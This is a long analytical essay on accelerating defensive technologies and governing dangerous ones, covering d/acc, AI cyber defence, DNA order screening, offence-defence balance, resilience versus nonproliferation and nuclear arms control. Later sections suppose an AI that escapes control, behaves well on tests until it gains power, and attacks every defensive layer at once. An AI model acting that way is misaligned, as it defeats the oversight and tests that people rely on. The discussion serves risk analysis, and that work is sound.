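Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, favours speeding up protective technologies and is much more reluctant to slow others down. He calls his approach d/acc, short for decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. In *d/acc* (2025), written about a year after he introduced the idea, he applies it to physical security, biology, computing and the information people rely on.

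His main illustration is an imaginary pandemic in 2042, after sewage monitoring has stopped two earlier outbreaks. At first, most people rely on filtered air alone. Later, about 60% wear a mask when a pocket device detects the virus and stay at home if they test positive. The disease dies out after two months, and nobody has to forbid a line of research or force everybody to comply. The arithmetic is plausible. Suppose that each infected person would otherwise infect three others, and that filters halve this to 1.5. If the 60% who take precautions then pass on two thirds fewer infections, the average falls to 0.9 and the outbreak shrinks.

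Buterin objects to slowing technology in general because delay deprives people of the benefits of growth and lets those who secretly carry on get ahead of those who stop. He accepts that slowing has worked to some extent, for example with nuclear weapons, but doesn't think it can work forever. He is just as wary of protection that a central authority controls, because the authority may itself be dangerous. Bostrom's original proposal didn't rule out centrally controlled protection, and it called for slowing dangerous technologies as well as speeding up protective ones.

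Buterin's critics object that there may not be enough time to build defences, and he finds this criticism the most compelling. If AI matches people at most tasks in three years and becomes superintelligent three years later, defences that need decades of work will come too late, so somebody must also slow the development of dangerous AI. His first answer is legal liability for harm. He would consider extending it to the owners of equipment that an AI system takes over, which would give them a strong reason to secure it.

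If that weren't enough, he would support the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for one or two years. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies all approved them each week, and the approval would cover every chip or none, so that no army could get an exemption. He presents this as a way to gain time for defences, since he expects whatever needs a supercomputer today to run on a laptop in about five years.

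Buterin's position is therefore close to Bostrom's in an emergency, but they differ on the default. This matters in practice because manufacturers would have to build the locks into chips years before anyone needed them. Governments that wait for clear evidence of danger may lose the option.

### Aiming AI work at defence

Proposals to direct AI towards defence have concentrated on cybersecurity. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) recommends giving defenders better access to AI than attackers have, by promoting access for some users, managing it for others and denying it by default where the danger is greatest. It also considers which defenders to favour, such as organisations that provide critical services but have weak security. In 2026 Anthropic's Project Glasswing put a version of this approach into practice, though Buterin's principles would count against letting one company choose who is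 protected first.

DARPA, the US military's research agency, paid for defensive tools directly. In August 2025 it held the final of the AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year contest in which AI systems had to find and repair software flaws without human help. The seven finalists found 54 of the flaws that the organisers had planted and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. The three best teams shared $8.5 million, and the finalists agreed to publish their systems as open-source software. Private funders have also supported defensive technology. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, reported in 2024 that the start-up incubator Entrepreneur First had launched a programme inspired by Buterin's essay.

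*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) is pessimistic about relying on such work because defences would have to be good enough against every weapon of mass destruction. If there were four kinds, and researchers had an independent 80% chance of finding an adequate defence against each, they would have only a 41% chance of finding all four. This objection is weaker for ordinary misuse, because a defence against one kind of attack still saves the people that attack would have killed. It is serious if the attacker is a capable AI system that can look for whichever defence is missing.

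### Seeing the danger coming

Developing protection in advance requires some idea of what the danger will be, and forecasts of technology have often been bad. When Hiram Maxim was asked whether his machine gun would make war more terrible, he replied that it would make war impossible. In the 1960s the Soviet scientist Pyotr Ufimtsev studied surfaces that do not reflect radar. His superiors told him the work had no significant military value, and the censors let him publish it. American engineers translated his book and used it in their stealth bomber project.

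Sandberg, who tells both stories, replies that forecasts are sometimes right, even though forecasting is unreliable. Physicists could tell that nuclear weapons would be far more destructive than ordinary bombs before anyone had built one, because nuclear reactions release so much more energy. It also helps when trends are steady, or when a technology spreads slowly enough for people to observe the harm while there is still time to respond. A forecast can be useful without being detailed. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) argues that it is often easier to warn of a class of threats than to work out how somebody would create a particular one. For example, a city that expects some airborne disease can improve its ventilation without knowing which virus will come.

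The approach also requires less foresight than it seems to. Sandbrink, Sandberg and their colleagues think it can still help when a harmful technology has already spread widely, and CFCs had been on sale for over 40 years when Molina and Rowland published their warning. But acting late is no help if the first accident could be so severe that nobody could respond afterwards. AI is also a general-purpose technology, and Sandberg warns that the effects of such technologies are especially hard to judge.

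### Telling protection from attack

Attackers can learn from work on defence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns of this for tools that find software flaws. Each system in DARPA's contest had one part to find flaws and another to repair them, and an attacker can download both and use only the first. Repairs also help attackers, who can compare the old program with the new one to see where the flaw was.

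The best approach is to prefer defences that reveal little to attackers. Clean air protects against many viruses without anyone having to make a new one, while some experiments meant to prepare for pandemics make viruses more transmissible. Sandberg suggests working on vaccines against whole families of viruses instead. Programmers can use languages that prevent entire classes of error. If defenders need a dangerous tool, they can get it first, but this helps only if they act before it spreads.

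### Having time to deploy it

A defence is useless until people install it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) notes that power stations and similar facilities sometimes leave flawed software unrepaired for years or decades, because the machines cannot stop running or the software's maker has gone out of business. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) predicts that slow-moving organisations will gain less from AI than their attackers do. It suggests that governments fund tools that let suppliers repair their customers' systems, so that protection does not depend on thousands of separate decisions.

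AI safety research may speed up AI development, leaving less time to make AI safe. Training models on people's ratings of their answers began partly as research into making AI do what people want. It also made chatbots much more useful, which encouraged investment in more powerful ones. Defenders of the research can reply that companies would soon have found a similar method anyway.

A better reply is to measure how the research changes the gap between the arrival of dangerous AI and the arrival of a reliable way to control it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the danger will arrive in year 10 and the control in year 14. Research that brings the control forward by three years and the danger by one narrows the gap from four years to two. If it instead brought the danger forward by four years, the gap would widen to five. Safety research can therefore be worthwhile even if it speeds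 up AI a little, but governments still lose time for anything the research doesn't accelerate, such as negotiating a treaty.

### Finding someone to pay

Markets tend to reward developing new capabilities before the safeguards for them. A company can charge for a more capable model, but much of the benefit of a safer world goes to people who never pay for it. Academic prestige may have a similar bias. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) suggests that researchers treat a new attack as a discovery about how a system behaves and a new defence as a temporary repair.

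Governments can instead pay to bring a technology forward. The Manhattan Project and the Moon landings probably each did so by a decade or more, but Sandberg thinks they are poor models because they used a noticeable share of a superpower's budget in an arms race. Solar power is a better model. The price of a panel has fallen by about 20% with each doubling of total shipments, so ten doublings reduce it to about a tenth of its starting level. Somebody had to buy the early, expensive panels before later ones could compete.

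Buterin wants to fund defences without putting a central body in charge. One method is quadratic funding, in which a common fund tops up small donations so that a project receives the square of the sum of the donations' square roots. If a hundred people give $1 each, their project gets $10,000, while a project with a single $100 donation gets only $100. Buterin admits that such schemes quickly become popularity contests, and that useful work the public never sees may get nothing.

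The ozone case suggests that money for protective technology can also come from companies facing restrictions on the harmful one. DuPont neglected its substitutes while CFCs were cheap and legal, and invested in them once governments were about to restrict CFCs. Speeding up protection may therefore depend on a credible threat to restrict the dangerous technology, which is a reason to doubt that defensive acceleration can work for long without restrictions. Buterin's liability rules might supply some of that pressure, if courts could enforce them against companies large enough to pay.

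## Defences and recovery once the technology has spread

When a dangerous technology spreads before anyone has protection against it, people can still limit the harm through what Bernardi and colleagues call adaptation, which takes three forms. Avoidance makes people less likely to use the technology harmfully, defence stops a harmful use from succeeding, and remedy limits the damage when one succeeds anyway.

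### One attack on a power grid

Suppose terrorists have an AI system that finds software flaws, and they want to black out a city in winter. Hackers with the resources of a state have already cut off electricity in Ukrainian cities without help from AI. Bernardi and colleagues think small groups may be more willing than states to do this because they fear retaliation less.

A government can make the attack harder, for example by requiring the grid operator to keep its control systems off the public internet. It can also try to deter the terrorists by agreeing with other governments to track and prosecute them. But the threat of prison works mainly on people who expect to be caught and care what happens to them afterwards, so it may not deter them much.

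If the terrorists attack anyway, the operator's own AI tools may already have found and repaired the flaw they try to exploit. Operators can also share warnings, so that a failed attack on one helps protect the rest.

Remedy begins once the power fails. Hospitals switch to backup generators, and engineers restart the grid, faster if they have rehearsed it. If parts of the grid can run separately, the blackout may stay in one district. A compensation scheme can spread the financial losses, though it saves few lives.

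Suppose, with invented numbers, that the terrorists have a 20% chance of attacking each year, an attack has a 50% chance of succeeding, and a successful attack kills 1,000 people. The expected toll is 100 deaths a year. Halving any one of these figures lowers it to 50, and halving all three lowers it to 12.5. A city that has no influence over terrorists can therefore save as many lives with generators that halve the deaths from a successful attack as a police force could by preventing half of the attacks.

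Defence and recovery require people to notice each threat, choose a response, carry it out and check whether it worked. Bernardi and colleagues define resilience as a society's capacity to keep repeating this cycle. With AI, even noticing the threat may be difficult, because AI often contributes to harm indirectly.

### Layers that fail together

The same reasoning applies to the largest disasters. In *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020) describe three layers of protection. Prevention keeps a catastrophe from starting, response keeps it from becoming global, and resilience, in their narrower sense, keeps a global catastrophe from causing extinction. Some people go months without outside contact and others have several years of stored food, so even a terrible pandemic might leave survivors who could rebuild.

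The probability p that a danger causes extinction is then

p = c × g × e,

where c is the chance that it gets past prevention, g is the chance that it then gets past the response, and e is the chance that it then gets past resilience. If each layer fails 10% of the time, independently of the others, the total is 0.1%. Halving the failure rate of any one layer halves the total.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues conclude that planners should ask which of the three layers' chances of failure they can halve the most times with their budget. A layer that nearly always fails is usually a poor choice. A large asteroid would cause global damage almost at once, so they would spend little on the response and more on deflecting asteroids and securing food. With a large enough budget, it is usually best to strengthen all three layers, because each gets harder to improve once the cheap improvements have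 been made.

This advice changes if a single event can defeat every layer. Suppose that, in addition to the ordinary failures, a common cause has a 2% chance (also an invented figure) of making all three layers fail together.

| | Ordinary failures only | With a 2% common cause |
|---|---|---|
| Total chance that the danger gets through | 0.10% | 2.10% |
| After halving one layer's ordinary failures | 0.05% | 2.05% |
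| After ending one layer's ordinary failures | 0% | 2.00% |
| After halving the common cause | – | 1.10% |

Halving one layer's ordinary failures now removes only about 2% of the total risk, while halving the common cause removes nearly half of it. Testing each layer separately would not reveal the problem. An inspector who found that each layer fails 11.8% of the time and multiplied the three figures would get a total of 0.16%, about a thirteenth of the true risk. The formula for p is still correct, because g and e refer to cases in which the earlier layers have already failed. Once prevention and response have both failed, resilience fails about 70% of the time.

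Cotton-Barratt and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis of how to divide a budget leaves out interactions between layers, but they give several examples of these interactions. A government should not keep its plans for a power cut on computers. Travel restrictions in a pandemic might delay research on a treatment. In the deadliest accident in aviation history, two planes collided on a runway. A terrorist attack elsewhere had diverted flights to the airport, and the crowding blocked the separate routes that normally keep taxiing planes away from planes taking off.

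In a blackout, the grid operator's alarms, the repair crews' phones and the controls of the hospital's generator might all depend on software with the same flaw. If so, a second generator of the same model would share that flaw and add much less protection than the city expects.

### Whether attack or defence is easier

How well these layers work depends partly on the offence–defence balance, the relative ease of attack and defence. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) show in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* that this balance can change just because both sides invest more, so it is not a fixed property of a technology, as people often assume.

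A wall along a whole border is clearly much more than twice as good as a wall along half of it, because invaders can go round the shorter wall. The Maginot Line, a set of French fortifications, did not extend along the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, and Germany took advantage of this in 1940. If both countries had spent twice as much, France might have done better.

The model for software concerns zero days, which are flaws that an attacker knows about and the defender does not. A program has N flaws. The attacker puts in enough effort to find A of them and the defender enough to find D, and each searches at random. As long as neither number exceeds N, the attacker can expect to have

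A × (N − D)/N

zero days. The fraction is the share of flaws that the defender has missed. If both sides make the same effort x, the result is x(N − x)/N, which rises until each side finds half of the flaws and then falls to zero. Garfinkel and Dafoe name this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling. At first, each side finds flaws that the other has missed, which helps only the attacker. Later, the defender has found nearly all of them and the attacker has little left to use.

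The model assumes that nobody adds new flaws and that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated. If automated tools lead both sides to the same flaws, the defender benefits, because a flaw both sides know about is not a zero day. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore think better tools could help either side in the short run, but would clearly favour defenders in the long run if defenders could find most of the flaws faster than programmers add new ones.

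The model also assumes that defenders repair every flaw they find. The table shows what happens in a program with 100 flaws if they repair only 30% of those they find. The 30% is an invented figure.

| Flaws that each side finds | Usable by the attacker if defenders repair every flaw they find | Usable by the attacker if defenders repair 30% of them |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16 | 19 |
| 40 | 24 | 35 |
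| 60 | 24 | 49 |
| 80 | 16 | 61 |
| 100 | 0 | 70 |

Better tools for both sides can eventually favour defenders only if defenders repair more than half of the flaws they find. When repairs are too slow to reach that share, better tools always help the attacker.

Many organisations are slow in practice. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* cites a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and only 19% had given staff any training in cybersecurity in the past year. This neglect was often a reasonable gamble, because skilled attackers were scarce and had better targets. If an attack costs $10,000 in skilled labour and brings in $4,000 on average, a criminal leaves the company alone. If AI lowers the cost to $1,000, the same company becomes worth attacking, although its software is no worse than before. (These amounts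 are invented.)

The balance between attackers and defenders depends on what people do as well as on the technology. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that defenders in critical sectors need reliable tools, but there are no standard methods for checking the quality of AI tools. Attackers, by contrast, can use tools that often fail. Better standards for defensive tools could therefore shift the balance towards defenders without any change in the AI models.

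### Screening orders for DNA

Screening DNA orders is one defence against dangerous viruses, and it does not depend on controlling AI models. Somebody who learned from a model how to make such a virus would still need the materials, and many laboratories buy custom-made DNA from specialised companies. Those companies can check the customer's identity and compare the order with known dangerous sequences. This is avoidance in Bernardi and colleagues' terms, and it works the same way whether the customer learned the method from AI or from a library.

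In the United States, screening began as a voluntary practice. According to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026), the government first issued guidance in 2010, and the industry turned it into its own standards. An April 2024 framework made screening a condition of federal funding for life sciences research (ASPR, *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*). In May 2025, a new executive order directed officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. In a June 2026 letter, the Office of Senator Ossoff complained that it was still unclear, more than 400 days later, whether a replacement existed.

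The US government issued a new policy on synthetic DNA on 5 November 2026. According to Wang (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese summary of a report in *Science*, federally funded researchers must buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from approved suppliers, who must verify their customers and screen orders. The rules take effect in stages over 340 days.

The policy does not bind companies or researchers who manage without federal money. A bill that Senator Tom Cotton introduced in January 2026 would require every provider to screen, according to Bergeson & Campbell's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. By April, the Senate had gone no further than the introduction, as AIP's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) shows. After the November policy came out, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit, was still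 urging Congress to cover everyone else, in NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*

Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that American rules may lead foreign suppliers to adopt screening to keep their American customers, even without a treaty. Britain, the European Union and New Zealand have their own initiatives.

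In October 2025, a study in *Science* also reported a technical weakness in the screening software, which missed some AI-redesigned protein sequences in computer tests. The study did not show that the redesigned proteins would be dangerous. Screening companies distributed fixes before it appeared, according to the Hindustan Times article *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*. Adaptation worked well in this case, but the need for such fixes means that screening requires maintenance funding every year.

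Other gaps are harder to fix with software. The biologist Kevin Esvelt, whom Wang quotes, supports the new policy but thinks a determined buyer could still get around it, partly because one supplier may not know what a customer orders from another. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, notes that machines already in laboratories are exempt and that people can modify a pathogen without ordering DNA. She also wants more money for vaccines and hospitals.

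*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (2026), by Joshua Monrad and two colleagues, describes what the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio would count as success by 2030. More than 80% of suppliers would screen both orders and customers, and 90% would recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If 80% of suppliers screened and 90% of those caught a dangerous order, a buyer who chose a supplier at random would fail 72% of the time. But a buyer who knew which suppliers did not screen could order from one of them unhindered. Monrad and colleagues therefore also want policies that make it hard for such buyers to know which suppliers screen.

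### The case for resilience over nonproliferation

Screening is one of the measures that Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan recommend in a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. The two computer scientists were answering the journalist Derek Thompson, who thinks that AI is unusual enough to justify extraordinary government action, including bans on selling some products. They want governments to put their main effort into resilience, which they define as the capacity of a system to withstand harm and adapt to it. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

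1. Misuse of AI usually requires further steps, such as getting into a network or buying materials, and defenders can block these steps wherever the AI came from.
2. Restrictions can keep a dangerous capability from spreading for a few months at most, because AI has no physical bottleneck like enriched uranium and the methods for building it are well known.
3. Governments that try to restrict it for longer will need increasingly intrusive controls, such as licences for models and limits on published research.
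4. If restriction is the main defence, one discovery that makes training much cheaper could defeat it, and the damage will be worse if nobody has prepared.
5. Therefore governments should invest mainly in resilience.

The first premise draws on *AI as Normal Technology*, an earlier essay by the same pair, also from the Knight First Amendment Institute. A model that writes a persuasive email cannot distinguish a marketer from a criminal who wants an employee's password. Email filters, browser warnings and staff training can stop the criminal whether a person or a machine wrote the message.

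Kapoor and Narayanan's main historical example is automated flaw-finding. Programmers have long had tools called fuzzers, which feed a program huge numbers of odd inputs until something breaks. Other tools work through the possible paths in a program's code. Both kinds found flaws on a scale no person could match, and anyone could download them for free. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that the tools mostly helped defence, because defenders used them too and had better access to their own systems. Society adapted to these tools without extraordinary restrictions, so it may be able to adapt to AI that finds flaws.

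They admit that earlier changes were painful. When computer worms were new, 15-year-olds brought down leading online shops and search engines. They expect AI to put schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk, and accept that restricting access may help in the short run.

The example is good evidence that a powerful tool can favour defenders even when everyone has it. It is weaker evidence about AI for two reasons. First, a fuzzer finds where a program breaks, and a skilled person then has to turn that flaw into an attack, whereas AI agents have already broken into real organisations by themselves. Second, fuzzers helped most where large companies paid engineers to make repairs, and the British survey suggests that much of the economy lacks such support. The analogy is weaker still for biology, because defenders cannot update human immune systems the way they update software.

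The third premise depends on how far governments go. Kapoor and Narayanan recall that after the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to post any bomb-making instructions online. The version that passed covered only people who knowingly aided a crime. A government's first reaction can be very broad, but a legislature can narrow it.

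*AI as Normal Technology* warns that if only a few companies are allowed to build powerful AI, many products will depend on the same model, and a weakness in that model will expose them all. Worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s for a similar reason. A restriction that adds a layer of prevention can therefore also add a common cause of failure.

### Time, money and combining the two

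The argument shows that restriction cannot be enough for long, but not that resilience will be ready in time. Toner, who also prefers resilience to indefinite restriction, suggests training the operators of critical infrastructure, stockpiling protective equipment and developing broad antiviral drugs. Each could take years, while the best open-weight models recently trailed the best models overall by about four months.

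Government can be slow even when a measure is fairly cheap and experts support it, as with DNA screening. The May 2025 order allowed 90 days for a new framework, but the policy took 18 months to come out. Phasing it in will take another 340 days, bringing the whole process to almost two and a half years. Four extra months gained by restricting AI models would have made very little difference to that timeline.

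Kapoor and Narayanan agree that governments have underinvested in resilience, and they plausibly explain why. Resilience requires legislators, agencies, local authorities and businesses to work together for years, whereas the executive can restrict a few AI companies by itself, and the companies bear much of the cost. They think governments should get better at ordinary governing, which would help with other technologies too. That is sensible long-term advice, but governments that cannot yet follow it still have to decide what to do about current models.

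Restriction and resilience are largely compatible. Toner favours combining them, and Kapoor and Narayanan accept a version of this when they say testing before release could give defenders more time. The remaining disagreement is mostly about how long restrictions should last and whether restriction or resilience should get more money.

Some measures do conflict. *AI as Normal Technology* sorts resilience policies into four groups. Three should help whatever AI turns out to be like: protecting institutions such as a free press, building expertise in government, and practical steps such as early warning systems and whistleblower protection. The fourth includes open model releases and more competition between developers, which Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They would still pursue these measures cautiously for now, while preparing to change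 course. But nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release, so changing course on that measure may be impossible.

### When the first failure is final

Societies have usually adapted by trial and error. Road deaths rose with the number of cars for much of the twentieth century, then began to fall around 1970 even though the number of cars kept growing. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* attributes the fall to seat belts, crumple zones, speed limits and changing attitudes to drunk driving. But many people died while engineers and governments learned what worked.

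A society can learn from a failure only if it survives. Suppose it needs ten serious failures to learn how to manage a technology, and each has a 5% chance of being unrecoverable. It then has only about a 60% chance of getting through all ten. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why learning from accidents, which worked for cars, could be reckless for a technology whose accidents are much larger.

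The hardest case is AI that escapes human control. Bernardi and colleagues apply their three kinds of measure, avoidance, defence and remedy, to it. For avoidance, governments could limit automated decisions in high-stakes work until the systems have proved trustworthy. For defence, they could require people to approve or audit important decisions. As a remedy, agencies could remove harmful AI systems from powerful positions, much as competition authorities break up companies. These ideas are reasonable for institutions that hand over decisions gradually. But the remedy works only if people can still remove the systems, and they may have lost that ability.

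Kapoor and Narayanan are more optimistic. In *AI as Normal Technology* they argue that organisations let a system make important decisions only after it has performed well on less important ones, so most badly behaved systems would fail early. They regard deception by AI as an engineering problem. They consider catastrophic misalignment, in which AI causes disaster by acting against its developers' intentions, the most speculative risk they discuss. They expect defences against misuse, such as better security for infrastructure, to help against misalignment too.

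Early tests filter out clumsy systems. They are much less reassuring about a system that recognises a test and behaves well until it has more power, because people would take its good record as a reason to give it that power. Toner's own doubts about adapting to a loss of control arise because humans have long dealt with people who misuse dangerous tools, but never with machines more capable than themselves.

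The arithmetic of layers supports her view. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues use the term "agency risk" for cases in which someone or something deliberately tries to reach everyone. Such an opponent may anticipate people's plans for survival. Unlike an asteroid, a hostile AI could look for the weakest point of each layer and attack them all together, which would make it a common cause of failure. If that is possible, adding ordinary layers helps far less than keeping such a system from existing or escaping.

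### Whether planning to adapt weakens effort at the source

Some people object that preparing for a danger makes others less willing to prevent it. This is a form of what economists call moral hazard, in which someone with insurance may take less care. An AI company that believes hospitals have good defences might release a risky model earlier, and a government might give up on a treaty for the same reason.

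For years, many environmentalists feared that discussing sea walls would give governments an excuse to go on burning coal. Al Gore called adaptation a kind of laziness in his 1992 book *Earth in the Balance*. In a 2007 *Nature* article, *Lifting the taboo on adaptation*, Roger Pielke, Gwyn Prins, Steve Rayner and Daniel Sarewitz argued that the taboo harmed poor countries, which were vulnerable to storms and droughts whatever happened to emissions. Gore later wrote that he had been wrong not to support both adaptation and emissions cuts from the start.

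There is little evidence that discussing adaptation weakens support for cutting emissions. *Considering local adaptation increases willingness to mitigate* (Evans, Milfont and Lawrence, 2014) found the opposite in New Zealand. Planning for a flood in one's own town may make the danger seem more real. But studies like this measure what the public say they would do, while the worry is mainly about governments and companies. A rich country that has protected its own coast has less to gain from cutting emissions, and surveys of attitudes cannot show how much this affects its policy.

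Even if better defences make people complacent, they can still be worth having, just as seat belts can save lives although some drivers take more risks. Complacency does more damage when it extends to a larger danger than the one the defences cover. Suppose, with invented numbers, that better cybersecurity prevents 500 expected deaths from blackouts but makes governments so confident about AI in general that the chance of extinction rises by 0.01 percentage points. With eight billion people alive, that is 800,000 expected deaths. Cybersecurity would still be worth having, but officials should not present it as protection against losing control of AI.

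The same objection applies to restriction. Kapoor and Narayanan complain in *AI as Normal Technology* that nonproliferation draws attention away from defences outside the models. A minister who believes that licences will keep dangerous AI away from terrorists has less reason to pay for a hospital's generator. Neither side has measured the size of the effect it describes. Neglecting the generators is probably the worse mistake when the threat is a blackout, because the capability to cause one will spread anyway, but neglecting restrictions at the source is worse when the threat is AI that people might be unable to control.

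## Keeping a dangerous technology under agreed limits

Rival governments can make a weapon less dangerous without giving it up. In *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), the economist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin wrote that arms control aims to make war less likely, to make it less destructive if it comes, and to reduce "the political and economic costs of being prepared for it". Abolishing a weapon may serve these aims, but it is not one of them. Two enemies that each keep thousands of nuclear warheads can still succeed by this standard if they become less likely to use them.

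Fewer weapons do not always make war less likely. A country whose only missiles stand in the open may fire them in a crisis for fear of losing them. If it adds missiles on submarines, which an enemy cannot easily find, it has less reason to fire first.

The aims can also conflict. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a nuclear war has a 1% chance of happening each year and would kill 100 million people. Suppose also that smaller arsenals would halve the deaths but make leaders fear war less, so that they become three times as likely to start one. Expected deaths would then rise from 1 million a year to 1.5 million.

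### What nuclear agreements have done

During the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962, one of Khrushchev's letters to Kennedy took nearly 12 hours to reach Washington and be decoded. The following June, the two governments agreed to set up a direct teleprinter link, the hotline. In the Six-Day War of 1967, President Johnson used it to explain why American aircraft had taken off in the Mediterranean. Soviet commanders might otherwise have mistaken the flights for an intervention. The hotline served the first of Schelling and Halperin's aims without removing any warheads. The table matches other nuclear measures to their aims.

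| Measure | Aim it mainly serves | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Hotline (1963) | War less likely, because leaders can explain accidents and false alarms | Every warhead |
| Locks on warheads | War less likely, because a thief or rogue officer cannot set off a weapon | Any attack that a leader orders |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty (1963) | Preparation less costly, mainly in health, because tests in the open air spread radioactive fallout | Underground tests |
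| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | War less likely and preparation less costly, because fewer countries have the bomb and their neighbours need not match them | The arsenals of five countries |
| Later cuts in arsenals | War less destructive | About 12,000 warheads, down from some 70,000 in the 1980s |

Even enemies can have reasons to help each other with safety. Trager (2022) writes in *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies* that the United States shared its warhead locks with the Soviet Union. An unauthorised Soviet launch would have killed Americans, so better Soviet locks would have protected both countries.

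### Why so few countries have the bomb

In March 1963, when there were four nuclear powers, Kennedy warned that a president in the 1970s might face a world with 15 to 25. There are nine today: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the first five may keep their weapons for now but must pursue disarmament. The other members promise not to acquire any. They also accept inspections and receive help with civilian nuclear power. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

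The difference between 25 and nine does not measure the treaty's effect. Kennedy was describing a danger to win support for a test ban, and many countries had other reasons to hold back. West Germany and Japan had American protection, and the US government pressed Taiwan and South Korea to stop their work on the bomb. Other countries abandoned their programmes because of cost or domestic politics.

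It is also hard to tell whether the treaty restrained its members or attracted countries that did not want the bomb. The political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016) and found that members were still less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. Statistical corrections can't account for every hidden difference between countries, but their finding is better evidence than the failed forecast.

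Trager cites critics who think the treaty system has done more harm than good because help with civilian nuclear power led some countries to build weapons they would not otherwise have built. India's first nuclear explosion, in 1974, used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes before the treaty existed. That case is therefore better evidence against careless exports than against the treaty.

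The Non-Proliferation Treaty, alliances and American pressure together probably reduced the number of nuclear states. The treaty's unfairness may have helped. Trager observes that arms control generally doesn't happen when it limits the power of the powerful, and that countries with a special status have a reason to stop others from gaining it. Countries without the weapon must also accept the bargain, so he stresses security guarantees for them.

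### Near misses

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors it was a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more than five. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered the satellites' launch detectors.

During the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped small explosive charges to make a Soviet submarine surface, without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts, the captain wanted to fire it and another officer, Vasily Arkhipov, dissuaded him. A hotline would have helped little, because the submarine had lost contact with Moscow.

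*Too Close for Comfort* (2014), a report from the research institute Chatham House, describes 13 cases since 1962 in which nuclear weapons were nearly used. Nobody knows how likely each case was to end in nuclear war. As an illustration, if each had an independent 5% chance, the chance of at least one war was 49%, and if each had a 1% chance, it was 12%. An optimist can say that safeguards worked in every case, and that Petrov's superiors might well have doubted the alarm too. The political scientist Benoît Pelopidas argues that some of these outcomes depended on luck rather than control. Petrov's case gives him some support, since another officer might have passed on the alarm as real.

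Decades without a rare catastrophe are weak evidence of how likely it is, so the absence of nuclear war between great powers since 1945 does not show that the risk is low. The chance of avoiding such a war from 1945 to 2026 would be about 44% if the annual risk were a constant 1%, and about 92% if it were 0.1%. Arms control may have greatly reduced the risk and still left it much too high.

Governments have not finished limiting nuclear weapons. At a summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, the leaders of the United States, China and Russia again declared that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *APEC Summit* (2026). They also promised to discuss reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, which is a much weaker commitment than a limit on warheads.

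### A treaty that one side broke

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then ran a secret programme that employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The authorities blamed contaminated meat, and the Russian government did not admit the military cause until 1992.

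The treaty failed to stop the Soviet programme. It may still have lowered the risk, because without it there might have been even more biological weapons. Trager argues that such agreements are important "even when they are violated". When he wrote, only one state, Syria, had recently claimed to have biological weapons, and scientists could not admit to working on them. He concedes that nobody can be very certain what countries would have built without the ban.

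Part of the restraint would probably have happened without the treaty. President Nixon had already ended the American programme in 1969. Trager acknowledges that some powerful countries agreed to the ban because they thought other weapons were more effective, so they cared less about checking compliance. A secret programme may also be more dangerous than an open one, because officials who deny an accident can delay the response to it.

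As with a ban that drives research abroad, a treaty's effect depends on how many programmes remain and how dangerous each becomes. For example, if a treaty ended eight of ten equally dangerous programmes but the other two countries secretly continued theirs, it would do net harm only if secrecy made those two programmes more than five times as dangerous.

This reasoning depends on the danger growing with the number of programmes. It is much less reassuring about a technology that would kill everyone as soon as anybody built it. If ten countries were each certain to succeed and eight stopped, everyone would still die, though perhaps a little later. People who think superintelligence is that kind of technology have good reason to want strict verification.

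### Bostrom's vulnerable world

The treaties so far concern governments, but small groups may one day be able to obtain a dangerous technology. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been beneficial or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. One of his examples is a nuclear weapon that anyone could make from common materials, the possibility that also troubled Sandberg.

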